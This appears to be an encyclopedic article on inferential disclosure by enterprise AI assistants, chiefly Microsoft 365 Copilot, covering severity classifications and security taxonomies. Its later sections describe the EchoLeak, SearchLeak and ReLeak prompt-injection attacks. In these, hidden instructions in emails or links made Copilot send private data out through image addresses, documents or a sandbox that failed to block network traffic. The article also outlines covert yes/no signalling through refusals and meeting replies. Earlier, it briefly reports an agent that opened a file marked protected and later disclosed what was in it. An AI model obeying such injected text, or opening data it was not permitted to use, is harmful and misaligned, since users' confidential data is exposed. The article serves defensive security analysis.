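# Inferential information disclosure in AI assistants that read company email, files and calendars

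## What an enterprise assistant reads and how it can leak by inference

Inferential information disclosure is a leak in which someone works out protected information from an AI model's behavior, without the model stating it. The model's answers, refusals, choices or response times vary with the private data in its input, and an observer infers the data from that variation. The name dates from 2023, when Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* put these leaks in a separate vulnerability class from flaws that reveal data directly.

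The problem is most pressing in enterprise assistants, which answer from a company's own email, files, chats and calendars. A prominent example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. These assistants read far more than they repeat. To answer a question about one meeting, an assistant may read a dozen emails and several files, any of which can affect the reply.

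### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks Copilot what to prepare for Thursday's meeting with the finance team. The language model behind Copilot has no information about that meeting, so Copilot first searches the employee's emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the common gateway to a customer's data. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot then adds what it finds to the question and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. The general technique of fetching relevant documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

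The search runs over a retrieval index, a searchable store of the documents. Microsoft's index for Copilot represents text as vectors (lists of numbers), which lie close together when the meanings are similar. A search for a colleague's email praising a vendor therefore also picks up words like "elated" and "amazed". One index covers text files on the organization's SharePoint sites, where companies keep shared documents. A personal index adds the employee's mailbox and working files.

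Agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, have broader access. Microsoft's *Work IQ overview* describes ten generic tools that let an agent read and act on mail, calendars, files, people, chats and sites. According to *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* (2026), Microsoft processes much of this material continuously. Much of this reading therefore happens before anyone asks a question.

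Before anything reaches the model, the search leaves out whatever the employee could not open personally, a step called permission trimming. Microsoft describes the index and Graph queries as "security trimmed", meaning that if a user has no access to a document, neither does Copilot when working for that user.

The model's input is now one long text. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) simulates an assistant of this type, whose input contains the company's standing instructions, the user's question and excerpts from the retrieved documents, in that order. The model uses all of this text to write its answer. Copilot then consults Graph and the index again, shows the answer, and saves the exchange in the employee's chat history.

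When current web information would help answer a question, Copilot also sends a short search query outside the company, to Bing. Parekh (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search*, describes an employee researching a company for a merger. The full request stays inside Microsoft's service, while a query such as "Company financials" goes to Bing without the name of the user or the employer. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Chat, the query may also include terms from uploaded files or from a page open in the Edge browser. Parekh lists merger research under "needs care", and a reader from a healthcare organization objected in a comment on the post that the essence of the prompt still leaves the company. That objection is fair, because a few words can be enough to support an inference if the recipient has some other way to tell who is asking.

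The assistant may also make a tool call, in which the model's output triggers an action in another program. Microsoft says Copilot Cowork sends emails, schedules meetings, posts in Teams and manages the user's calendar. Microsoft requires a person to start or approve actions that send content out, but a person who approves a harmless-looking meeting request may not notice what it reveals.

### Who can observe what

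Permission trimming limits the model's input to what the person asking is allowed to access. But other people see parts of the output, and they may have much narrower access rights.

| Observer | What the observer can see |
|---|---|
| The user | Answers, refusals, cited sources, delays, and the keywords of any web search |
| A colleague | Answers to the colleague's own questions about shared files; messages, invitations and documents that the user's assistant produces |
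| An outside sender | Replies, accepted or declined meetings, and any request the assistant makes to a server the sender controls |
| A website or search engine | Search terms and page requests, with their order and timing |
| A network observer | The size and timing of encrypted messages, without their text |

The network observer relies on a side channel, an observable by-product of a system's work that carries information, such as timing or message size. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists side channels among the risks of systems built around language models, separately from leaks of training data and from exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read.

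### Direct and inferential disclosure

Suppose a finance director's calendar has a private entry for Thursday at two o'clock titled "Merger talks with Halden". The director's assistant reads the whole calendar and handles requests from colleagues. If a colleague asks what the director is doing on Thursday afternoon and the assistant replies with the entry's title, that is direct disclosure, because the protected data itself has reached someone not entitled to it.

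Now suppose the assistant follows an instruction never to mention private entries. The colleague asks for an hour on Thursday. The assistant offers to move the budget review, a one-to-one and lunch, but does not offer the two o'clock slot. The colleague then asks it to arrange introductory calls with Halden and three other firms, and it books all except the one with Halden. This is inferential disclosure, because no reply has contained any part of the entry, yet the colleague now has a good idea of what it is.

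The distinction is older than language models. In the *NCSC Technical Report*, published by the US National Computer Security Center in 1996, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues separated information that a system reveals from information that an unauthorized person deduces, "with some level of confidence often less than 100%". The form of a reply does not settle which kind of leak has occurred. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which a model already had a protected value in its input. The value appeared in 52 final answers, including 27 refusals that disclosed it directly by quoting it while declining the request.

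The word "indirect" causes confusion here. In one use, it describes the route that data takes. A prompt injection is text that a model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction, and writers call it indirect when the text arrives in an email or a document instead of the user's own question. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, an outsider's email carried such instructions, and the user's data went to an external server. This was direct disclosure because the data itself reached the server, even though the route was roundabout.

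"Indirect" can also describe a deduction. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer used "indirect disclosures" to mean facts that a person works out by arithmetic on published totals. Balashov and colleagues group the two senses together, classing both an injected email and a series of innocent questions as indirect attacks. The two need different defenses, because blocking outgoing links may stop the email attack but won't stop a colleague from deducing confidential information by asking questions.

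### How evidence adds up

Most inferences fall short of proof, so the thing to measure is how far a reply moves the observer's estimate. Take a colleague who puts the chance of a merger at 10% and asks the assistant about it. Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of the time if a merger file exists, and 5% of the time if there is no such file. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

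P(merger | refusal) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.090 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

One refusal has raised the estimate from one in ten to two in three. An ordinary answer would have cut it to about 1%. The effect of a refusal depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates, which is 18 to 1 here. A second refusal with the same ratio would raise the estimate to about 97%, if it came from a separate question and did not merely repeat the first result. If the assistant refused 90% of merger questions whether or not a file existed, the ratio would be 1 and the colleague would learn nothing.

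The colleague can easily estimate the 5% rate by asking about mergers that certainly do not exist. The 90% rate is usually a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it very much. If it were 50% instead, one refusal would still raise the estimated probability of a merger to about 53%.

The *Glomarization FAQ* makes the same point with a police interview. A suspect truthfully denies robbing a bank and selling drugs, then declines to answer about a petty offense, so the police infer that he committed it. Short of lying, the only safe policy is to refuse every question of that type, including those with harmless answers. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, reached a similar result for databases that lack some of the requested information. Such a database has to refuse more often than first seems necessary, because otherwise users can draw conclusions from the pattern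 of refusals.

Language models sometimes reveal information by the way they refuse to give it. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests in which one person asked a model about another person's record, for instance whether it contained a mental-health diagnosis. Some models, among them Qwen3 and Apertus, worked out the answer in their reasoning before replying, and their refusals could then reveal the diagnosis. Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 32B Think checked the access rule or the identity of the person asking. A refusal that depends only on who is asking reveals nothing about the record. These two models also refused more often, and impersonation worked less well against them.

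The same tests show that a measure of direct leaks can be misleading. Turning on reasoning reduced direct leaks from the larger Qwen3 model from 13% to 1%. But when a model computed the requested value in its reasoning, its answers to questions about derived facts became more accurate.

Ordinary, cooperative answers can also leak information. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but when it was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument with a warm amber glow to its wood. The researchers measured the leak by having a second model guess the word in up to 20 rounds, or pick which of two stories went with a given word, where chance is 50%. A secret can influence the many small choices involved in writing a story, and it could do the same in a draft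 reply to an investor when the assistant has been told not to mention that the company is short of capital.

Information about a secret with many possible values can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. A random nine-digit code has a billion possible values, so it holds about 30 bits (log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9). Someone who asks whether the code is above 500 million, and then keeps halving the remaining range, needs 30 correct answers to find it, none of which states a digit of the code.

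Errors slow this down without stopping it. If 10% of the answers are wrong, at random, each one carries:

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

Balashov and colleagues show that the number of questions an attacker needs is roughly the uncertainty in the secret divided by the information in each answer. Here, dividing 29.9 by 0.53 gives a minimum of 57 questions for reliable recovery, and a practical method would need somewhat more. They also describe how an attacker can disguise the questions by asking for a joke if a password contains a certain letter and a weather report if it does not, so that neither reply looks sensitive to a filter.

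By this measure, it takes much less information to reveal a merger than a code. A yes/no fact with a prior probability of 10% holds less than half a bit of uncertainty. The same goes for a layoff, a lawsuit or a diagnosis, and such facts are common in company mailboxes.

### What permission trimming protects

Each of these examples depends on private data influencing the reply. If trimming keeps the merger file out of the model's input, the file cannot affect the answer or cause a difference between the two refusal rates. Instructions to the model cannot guarantee this.

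A case in *PrivacyPeek* (2026) shows how relying on an agent's discretion can fail. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned to report the compliance status of one clinical trial. It also opened a confidential assessment, although the file's name and description marked it as protected. The assessment showed that a participant had wanted to withdraw. The agent left this out of its report, so an audit of the report alone would have found nothing wrong. But when later asked whether the participant had wanted to withdraw, the agent confirmed it.

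Over-shared files are the most common weakness of permission trimming, which works as designed in these cases but enforces permissions that are wrong. Employees often have access to far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) starts with a comedy sketch in which Copilot is helping an employee write her quarterly goals when it tells her, from a restructuring file, that her job ends in February. The sketch is fiction, but Microsoft counts oversharing among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that permission systems assumed "enough friction would deter overly curious humans", and that agents do not tire.

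Microsoft's design limits this a little. Sharing a file through a link that works for everyone in the organization does not by itself add it to the company-wide index. The file enters an employee's personal index only after that employee opens the link.

Stale copies are harder to track. An employee who loses access to a file may still have last month's version as an email attachment, or an old answer about it in the chat history. The assistant's index is another copy that can become outdated. Microsoft indexes changes to a document immediately and new files on shared sites daily, and it applies the current user's access rights during grounding. A system that stored old permissions with old text could keep showing that text to people who have since lost access.

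An email from a stranger passes the trimming step because the recipient is entitled to read it, and it can enter the same input as the recipient's private files. If the email contains a prompt injection, the attacker can reach whatever the recipient can. Microsoft correctly presents this as a limit on the damage, but it offers little reassurance when the recipient is a finance director. Microsoft also runs classifiers that look for injected instructions. These do not help when the stranger sends an honest meeting request and learns something from how the assistant handles it.

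### The inference problem in databases

Even with perfect trimming, a person can combine permitted answers to infer a forbidden fact, a problem database researchers described decades ago. Denning and Schlorer give the example of an electrical engineering department with one female professor. Suppose the database hides individual salaries but allows queries for totals. If all the professors together earn $1,250,000 and the men earn $1,130,000, the woman earns $120,000.

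Ordinary access control does not protect against this because it evaluates each request separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) criticized existing mechanisms for ignoring what a database had already released. *Data Security*, a survey for general readers, treated inference controls as distinct from access controls, which govern who may read what, and flow controls, which govern where the values may go afterward.

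Denning and Schlorer divide inference controls into two families. Restriction withholds some harmless statistics because they would expose sensitive ones, and perturbation adds noise to the data or the results. A database that refuses totals over very small groups must also refuse totals over very large ones, since subtracting a large group's total from the total for everyone gives the total for a small group. Each control makes the database less useful. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that privacy controls for RAG likewise commonly reduce utility, speed or retrieval quality.

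Ashby and colleagues add that an observer may draw on missing data, on data that disappears or changes, and on common knowledge from outside the database. They also note that the inference works whether or not the secret is in the database, because the observer uses only permitted information. An employee who is allowed to open the travel bookings, the room reservations and the legal budget might work out the merger from those alone, and an assistant can gather them in seconds. Removing the merger file from the assistant's input would not change the employee's conclusion.

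## Microsoft's definition of the class and its severity scale

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles vulnerability reports from outside researchers, uses a published severity classification, or bug bar, to separate leaks that need fixing from deductions that involve no product flaw. For example, an employee might work out a coming merger from files that the whole company is allowed to open. Microsoft announced the bug bar for AI systems on August 8, 2023. It added three categories to the company's existing list, including inferential information disclosure.

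The attacks in this category were already known. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had described nine threats to machine learning systems in a supplement to Microsoft's older bug bar. The nine included model stealing, in which an attacker rebuilds a model by querying it; model inversion, which recovers private features of the training data; and membership inference, which establishes whether a given record was in that data. The 2019 list did not separate these three from other threats, such as data poisoning or colored light that makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign.

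Microsoft's 2023 announcement grouped disclosure vulnerabilities by how the attacker gets the information. Ordinary information disclosure vulnerabilities "directly reveal the impacted data", whereas inferential ones "permit something to be inferred about the impacted data". For example, an attacker who downloads a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) from a misconfigured storage account is exploiting an information disclosure flaw, while one who builds a working copy by asking the model enough questions is exploiting an inferential one.

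### What counts as a finding

Under Microsoft's definition, the attacker infers something about the model's training data, its architecture and weights, or its inference-time input, which is whatever the model receives when it produces an answer. The input matters most for an enterprise assistant, because retrieved emails and files go there and not into the training data. The other two become relevant when a company trains or fine-tunes a model on its own records.

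The attacker must also draw the inference by using the model itself, for example through its legitimate interface. Microsoft uses its older definitions to assess leaks that happen in other ways.

The last condition is that the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy". A reply that makes a merger seem only slightly more likely does not qualify. The condition applies to what a potential attacker could attain, so a researcher's finding may still qualify after a weak first demonstration if a more patient attacker could do better.

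### The ratings

Microsoft rates a finding as critical, important, moderate or low, depending on what the attacker can infer and how sensitive the underlying data is. The ratings below are Microsoft's, but the office examples are hypothetical.

| Type | Office example | Highly confidential or confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A manager learns that a particular complaint was in the training data of the HR department's model | Moderate | Low | Low |
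| Attribute inference | A colleague knows the name, team and start date in a training record, and infers the salary | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | A supplier infers what share of the support tickets in the training data concern a safety fault | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | A user gets the model to reproduce most of a customer's letter from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
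| Model stealing | A competitor queries a contract-review model until it can build an equivalent copy | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction | A colleague recovers part of the finance director's question about Halden | Important | Low | Low |

For model stealing, the relevant sensitivity is that of the model's architecture and weights. This is the only type that can be rated critical. Microsoft does not explain why, but a possible reason appears in the 2019 supplement, where Marshall and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the model can recover features of the training data from it. The attacker can also develop new attacks offline, where the owner cannot notice them.

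The lower rating for membership inference makes sense if the attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was in the training data. In an office, however, that fact may itself be the sensitive information. If an HR department trains a model only on grievance files, anyone who learns that a colleague's record was in the training data also learns that the colleague was involved in a grievance. This finding is moderate at most if classed as membership inference, but could be important if classed as attribute inference, with "has a grievance file" as the attribute.

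That difference may affect how soon Microsoft fixes a flaw. In its classification for online services, Microsoft promises always to prioritize important and critical issues. If the same policy applies to AI systems, membership and property inference can never qualify for guaranteed priority, however sensitive the data. However, Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its severity ratings are not entirely mechanical.

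### How Microsoft grades data

The sensitivity levels come from that online services classification, which Microsoft (2023) published in April, four months before the AI classification. The examples here are selected from Microsoft's.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confidential | Disclosure would cause significant business harm | Payment data, customer data, software tokens, future sales plans |
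| Confidential | Disclosure would cause moderate business harm | Confidential source code, business account data |
| General | Business data not meant for the public | Zip codes not tied to a person, real-time location data |
| Public | Data designed for public consumption | Open source code, announced financial reports |

The four levels do little to separate one mailbox finding from another. Microsoft counts customer data as highly confidential, so a literal reading puts everything in a customer's mailbox at the top level, even lunch invitations. The AI table also makes no distinction between highly confidential and confidential data. The rating for an enterprise assistant will therefore depend mainly on which type of inference Microsoft decides the researcher has found.

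Some inferences are hard to place even on the data scale. For example, an assistant's scheduling replies might reveal an executive's current location. Microsoft lists real-time location data as general, but this location also comes from a customer's calendar, which would make it highly confidential. Microsoft allows case-by-case exceptions, and this seems a good candidate for one.

Microsoft's online services classification also covers direct access to similar data. A missing access control is rated critical if it exposes another customer's sensitive data, and important if it lets an unprivileged user read data meant for a privileged user. Input extraction is rated important at most. So when an attacker from another company recovers highly confidential input through the model, the rating is one step lower than if the attacker had read such data through a missing access control. Between colleagues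 in the same company, the two ratings can be equal.

Microsoft calls one customer's separate area of a service a tenant. It now counts a flaw as cross-tenant only if an attacker can reach any other tenant's data, not just the data of one tenant chosen in advance. The AI table makes no similar distinction between a curious colleague and a stranger.

The online services document also covers an older inferential leak called user enumeration, which means finding out which accounts exist on a service, often because a login page responds differently to real and invented names. Microsoft rates this important if the target has no rate limit or no logging. Membership inference works similarly, in that the attacker guesses a record and uses the response to confirm it, but Microsoft rates it moderate at most. The rate limit is a sensible factor to consider because it controls how many guesses an attacker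 can make. The AI table could account for it only through the general allowance for ease of exploitation.

### Changes since 2023

Microsoft has changed its position most clearly on system prompts, the standing instructions that an application gives its model. The 2023 announcement listed prompt extraction as a type of inferential disclosure, and Microsoft gave the system prompt as an example of data whose classification would set the severity. By November 2024, Microsoft had marked prompt extraction "not in scope", whatever the prompt's classification. In the June 2026 version, Microsoft does not count prompt extraction as a vulnerability.

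The last change matters because the 2026 wording no longer suggests that there is a security flaw to discuss. In 2023 Microsoft explained that "not in scope" usually meant that a problem affected only the attacker, and it encouraged researchers to send such cases to the product team. Under that definition, an issue could be real and still fall outside the security center's work.

There is a good argument for this. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, notes in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application and watching the results. Keeping the prompt secret is therefore a poor security control. But a colleague who has read the prompt's rules knows which refusals depend on private data, and this can make other inferences easier. And if an administrator has written "never mention Halden"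 into the prompt, the prompt itself reveals the secret.

The June 2026 version also dropped model manipulation, one of the three categories in the 2023 version. That category covered tampering with a model during training, for instance by adding poisoned records that create a hidden trigger. Microsoft rated such poisoning critical when the affected model made decisions about other users or generated content for them. Microsoft can still assess poisoning under its older categories or at its own discretion, but the scale no longer has a dedicated row where researchers can look up its severity.

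### Cases the table does not settle

The 2023 announcement and the table define the class differently. The announcement distinguishes inferential from direct disclosure by whether the attacker infers something about the data or obtains the data itself. Two rows of the table do not fit that definition, because training data reconstruction recovers a record and input extraction can recover another user's words. In Microsoft's example of input extraction, a specially crafted input causes the model to reveal part of another user's input to the attacker. If the model prints the finance director's question about Halden, the colleague has received the protected data itself. This is direct disclosure under the announcement's definition, but Microsoft classifies it as inferential because the attacker obtained the data through the model.

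The announcement's simple contrast was easier to maintain because the announcement does not mention training data reconstruction. The table should prevail where it differs from the announcement, since Microsoft calls the announcement's descriptions reference material and sends readers to the classification for the normative definitions.

The announcement defines input extraction more broadly than the table does. It covers "information about another user's inputs", while the table covers only the ability to "extract or reconstruct" those inputs. In the earlier example, the colleague who notices that the director's assistant books calls with every firm except Halden learns something about a calendar entry in the model's input without recovering any of its text. The announcement's wording would cover this, but the table's might not. It is also unclear whether a calendar entry that the assistant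 fetched by itself is a user's input, since nobody typed it into the assistant.

Attribute inference, which means working out an unknown detail of a record, would describe the colleague's discovery better, but the table defines it only for training data. The broad definition of the class appears to include the Halden case because it mentions inference-time input data. No row in the table clearly covers the case, even though it is about the simplest inferential leak an office assistant can have.

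The membership inference row also covers only training data, so as written it does not apply to an attacker who wants to know whether a document is in a retrieval index. The Interrogation Attack tests for this by asking an assistant natural-looking questions. The answers could reveal that a company holds a particular legal opinion or a rival's confidential price list. By analogy with the membership row, the finding would be rated moderate. It could be rated important if Microsoft treated it as input extraction, but the attacker already had the document and has not extracted anything.

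Microsoft also publishes no figure for what counts as sufficient confidence or accuracy. In the earlier merger example, the colleague's estimate rose to 67% after one refusal and to about 97% after a second. An engineer assessing the report could accept only the 97% estimate as sufficient, or accept both, without contradicting Microsoft's text.

The same attack can also look very different when judged by confidence rather than accuracy. Suppose a membership test correctly identifies 80% of the records that were in the training data (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 5% of those that were not (its false positive rate). If a researcher tries it on 100 records of each type, it flags 80 members and 5 non-members, so 80 of its 85 flags, or 94%, are correct.

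An attacker guessing at records in a real company will usually have fewer hits. If only 1% of 10,000 guesses are real members, the test flags 80 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members:

P(member | flag) = 80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

The test's overall accuracy in this setting is about 95%, but answering "no" every time would be right 99% of the time. The 95% figure therefore means little without the two error rates and the share of guesses that are likely to be correct. Microsoft may well have sound internal practice on this, but researchers can't tell from the published text what evidence would be enough.

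Because the definition requires use of the model itself, it is unclear whether it covers side channels. A user who times the assistant's replies is at least using the model. Someone who watches the size of encrypted messages on the office network never sends the model anything, so a strict reader could classify that attack as ordinary information disclosure. A looser reading would include it, because the model's output determines those sizes.

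Microsoft can still accept a finding despite these gaps. It acknowledges that its list may be incomplete, reserves the right to classify unlisted vulnerabilities at its discretion, and may change the classifications at any time. But a missing row makes the outcome harder to predict for a researcher deciding whether to spend weeks on careful measurement.

### The boundary with inference manipulation

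The neighboring category, inference manipulation, covers attacks, mainly prompt injection, that change a model's response to an individual request without changing the model. Microsoft rates an injection "critical" if it can exfiltrate another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating is "important". Microsoft treats an injection that only influences the output as a content issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

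These criteria have changed too. In 2023 Microsoft used the name "command injection" and required the inserted text to change the model's behavior substantially. Just being able to insert text into a prompt was not enough. Severity was higher when other users saw the manipulated response or when it affected decisions about those users. The current criteria of data theft, privileged actions and clicks are easier to check.

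In a typical inferential attack, the model may be working as its designers intended. The colleague asking for meeting slots does not trick the assistant into ignoring anyone's instructions. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the attacker's email changed what Copilot did, so the attack belongs under inference manipulation.

The categories overlap when an attacker uses an injection to make an inference possible. Suppose an outsider emails the finance director with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to accept the sender's meeting request if the mailbox mentions Halden, and to decline it otherwise. The outsider receives only an ordinary acceptance or refusal. If Microsoft counts that one yes/no answer as exfiltrating another user's data, and the director does not have to click anything, the finding is critical. If Microsoft focuses on the deduction instead, the closest row is input extraction,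 which is rated important at most. The first reading seems more natural, because the injection created the signal and the assistant acted on the attacker's behalf.

Input extraction has a similar problem. Microsoft's example relies on a "specially crafted input", which could easily be an injected instruction. The same stolen text might then be rated critical as prompt injection or important as input extraction, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

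### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

Microsoft said in 2023 that its categories resembled those of three public taxonomies but did not map onto them one to one. All three have since changed, and each divides the subject differently.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It lists privacy attacks for both predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. These attacks are the closest match to Microsoft's class, although "privacy" refers to what the victim loses and "inferential" to how the attacker gets it. The taxonomy does not assign severities to individual reports, so it can't be used to rate how serious a particular inference is.

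MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. Five months later, in February 2026, version 5.4.0 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

Half of the rows in Microsoft's table have fairly clear equivalents in MITRE's ATLAS. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* lists these as Infer Training Data Membership, which corresponds to membership inference; Invert ML Model, which is closest to training data reconstruction; and Extract ML Model, which corresponds to model stealing. ATLAS numbers all three as parts of a single technique, so MITRE also treats them as related. Their names refer to training data and models, so the contents of an assistant's input are as hard to place under them as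 in most of Microsoft's table.

ATLAS also handles uncertain evidence differently from Microsoft. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has given each technique a maturity level, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An inference attack can therefore enter the catalog based on a laboratory result. The same result matters to Microsoft only if an attacker could draw sufficiently reliable conclusions from it.

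OWASP's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models comes closest to the office cases. The current edition is dated August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It spreads inferential disclosure over several entries. The second entry, sensitive information disclosure, extends well beyond the text of an answer. *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), by the testing company Respan, describes timing, response length and cache behavior (whether the system reuses stored results) as possible disclosure channels under this entry. Model theft falls under the sixth entry, unbounded consumption, because copying a model requires a great many queries.

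OWASP's list puts system prompts in eighth place, under hidden context exposure. According to Respan, this category covers extracting, inferring or reconstructing any instructions or operational context not intended for the user, including retrieved policy text. OWASP's advice is still compatible with Microsoft's position that a leaked system prompt is not a vulnerability. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that developers should assume outsiders can discover this material and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

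The ninth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers the retrieval index, which is missing from Microsoft's table. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* explains that many systems search the entire index for similar text before they remove results that the user is not allowed to see. The number of results, their similarity scores or the time taken can then reveal another customer's document, even though the system never returns it. HackerDNA, which sells security training, tells testers to measure these quantities and to treat a successful inference as a finding even if no document comes back. A researcher who does this with a Microsoft product can point to a recognized risk, but Microsoft would still decide the severity, because OWASP's list ranks types of risk and does not rate individual flaws.

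## The Copilot email attacks: data sent out directly

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of attacks, which they named EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak. In each, Microsoft 365 Copilot sent a user's private data to an outsider's server. All three are direct disclosure, because the attacker received the actual words of an email or file without having to infer anything.

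In each attack, an outsider's text gets into the model's input alongside private data. The text makes the model produce something that contains the data, such as the web address of an image. Another program then requests that address, and the attacker's server logs the data.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak began with an ordinary email from outside the company, which the recipient did not have to open. The email stayed in the mailbox until the recipient asked Copilot a work question and Copilot retrieved it as relevant. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the attack zero-click, meaning it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use of the product.

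The uncertain part was whether Copilot would retrieve the email. Because Copilot searches by meaning, an email about one subject would come up only when the victim asked about that subject. Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security therefore wrote one long email covering many workplace subjects, including onboarding and leave of absence. They expected the index to store it in pieces, each of which could match a different question. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate. An attacker targeting one particular employee might have had to wait a long time.

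Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the model's input contained the attacker's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any files or messages Copilot had fetched for the answer. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information in that input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

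Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained the stolen text. Browsers load images automatically, so the victim's browser requested the address, and a Microsoft Teams service passed the request on to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack used a link instead, which the victim would have had to click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes four weaknesses that the attack combined. Fixing one of them might have stopped this version, but the paper also recommends changes to the underlying design, such as making access to data depend on where an instruction came from.

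Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, according to a news report on techwormom.pages.dev. The security news site BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. On June 11, Microsoft published a CVE record, which publicly identifies a vulnerability. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity scale.

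There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes a June 14, 2025 assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack, so the lack of victims reflects timing more than difficulty.

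### SearchLeak

On June 15, 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that started with a link to Microsoft's own website (Taler, 2026). The attacker put instructions in the part of the link's address meant for a search query. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files, followed the instructions. The attacker could send the link by email, Teams or WhatsApp.

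In EchoLeak, the attacker could get only what Copilot had already fetched. A SearchLeak attacker could choose what to look for, because the instructions started a new search of the employee's mailbox. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so permission trimming did not stop the attack.

The data again left in the address of an image. This time the browser requested the image through Bing, whose server then requested it from the attacker's server. In Taler's demonstration, the attacker's log recorded an email title that contained a security code for logging in to an account. Taler also lists salary files, acquisition plans and meeting notes as data an attacker could reach. The demonstration covers only the email title, but the broader claim is plausible because Copilot could search all of these sources.

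Microsoft fixed SearchLeak before the public heard of it. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the fix to early June, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated June 4, describes the flaw as already fully mitigated. Taler does not say when Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), Microsoft reserved the CVE number on April 30, but a company can reserve a number some time before or after it receives a report.

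Microsoft's advisory says that nobody had exploited the flaw, but the advisory came out 11 days before Varonis published the method. *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the vulnerability tracker cvefeed.io, lists one public exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub. This listing appears to be an automatic scanner's error, because the entry describes an archive of technology newsletters.

### ReLeak

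Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed ReLeak on December 3, 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks on Copilot. Each begins as EchoLeak did: when the victim asks an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves an unopened email along with the victim's private data.

The attacks differ in how the data gets out, as Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. In the image attack, Copilot put confidential information in an image's address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server when the victim's browser loaded the image. In the file attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with the data in its address. The data left the company later, when Microsoft's background processing accessed the document. The victim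 would have had little reason to connect the leak with the original question.

The code attack was the most direct. Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network access. The isolation failed, and a program sent confidential data directly to an outside server. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented the block on outgoing traffic, so a customer who checked the documentation would have felt safe.

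Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code flaw within 50 days, but took at least 83 days to fix the file flaw and at least 87 to fix the image flaw. The image flaw is the most awkward for Microsoft because it sent data out through Bing, as SearchLeak had. Whatever Microsoft changed in June did not close every route through that service.

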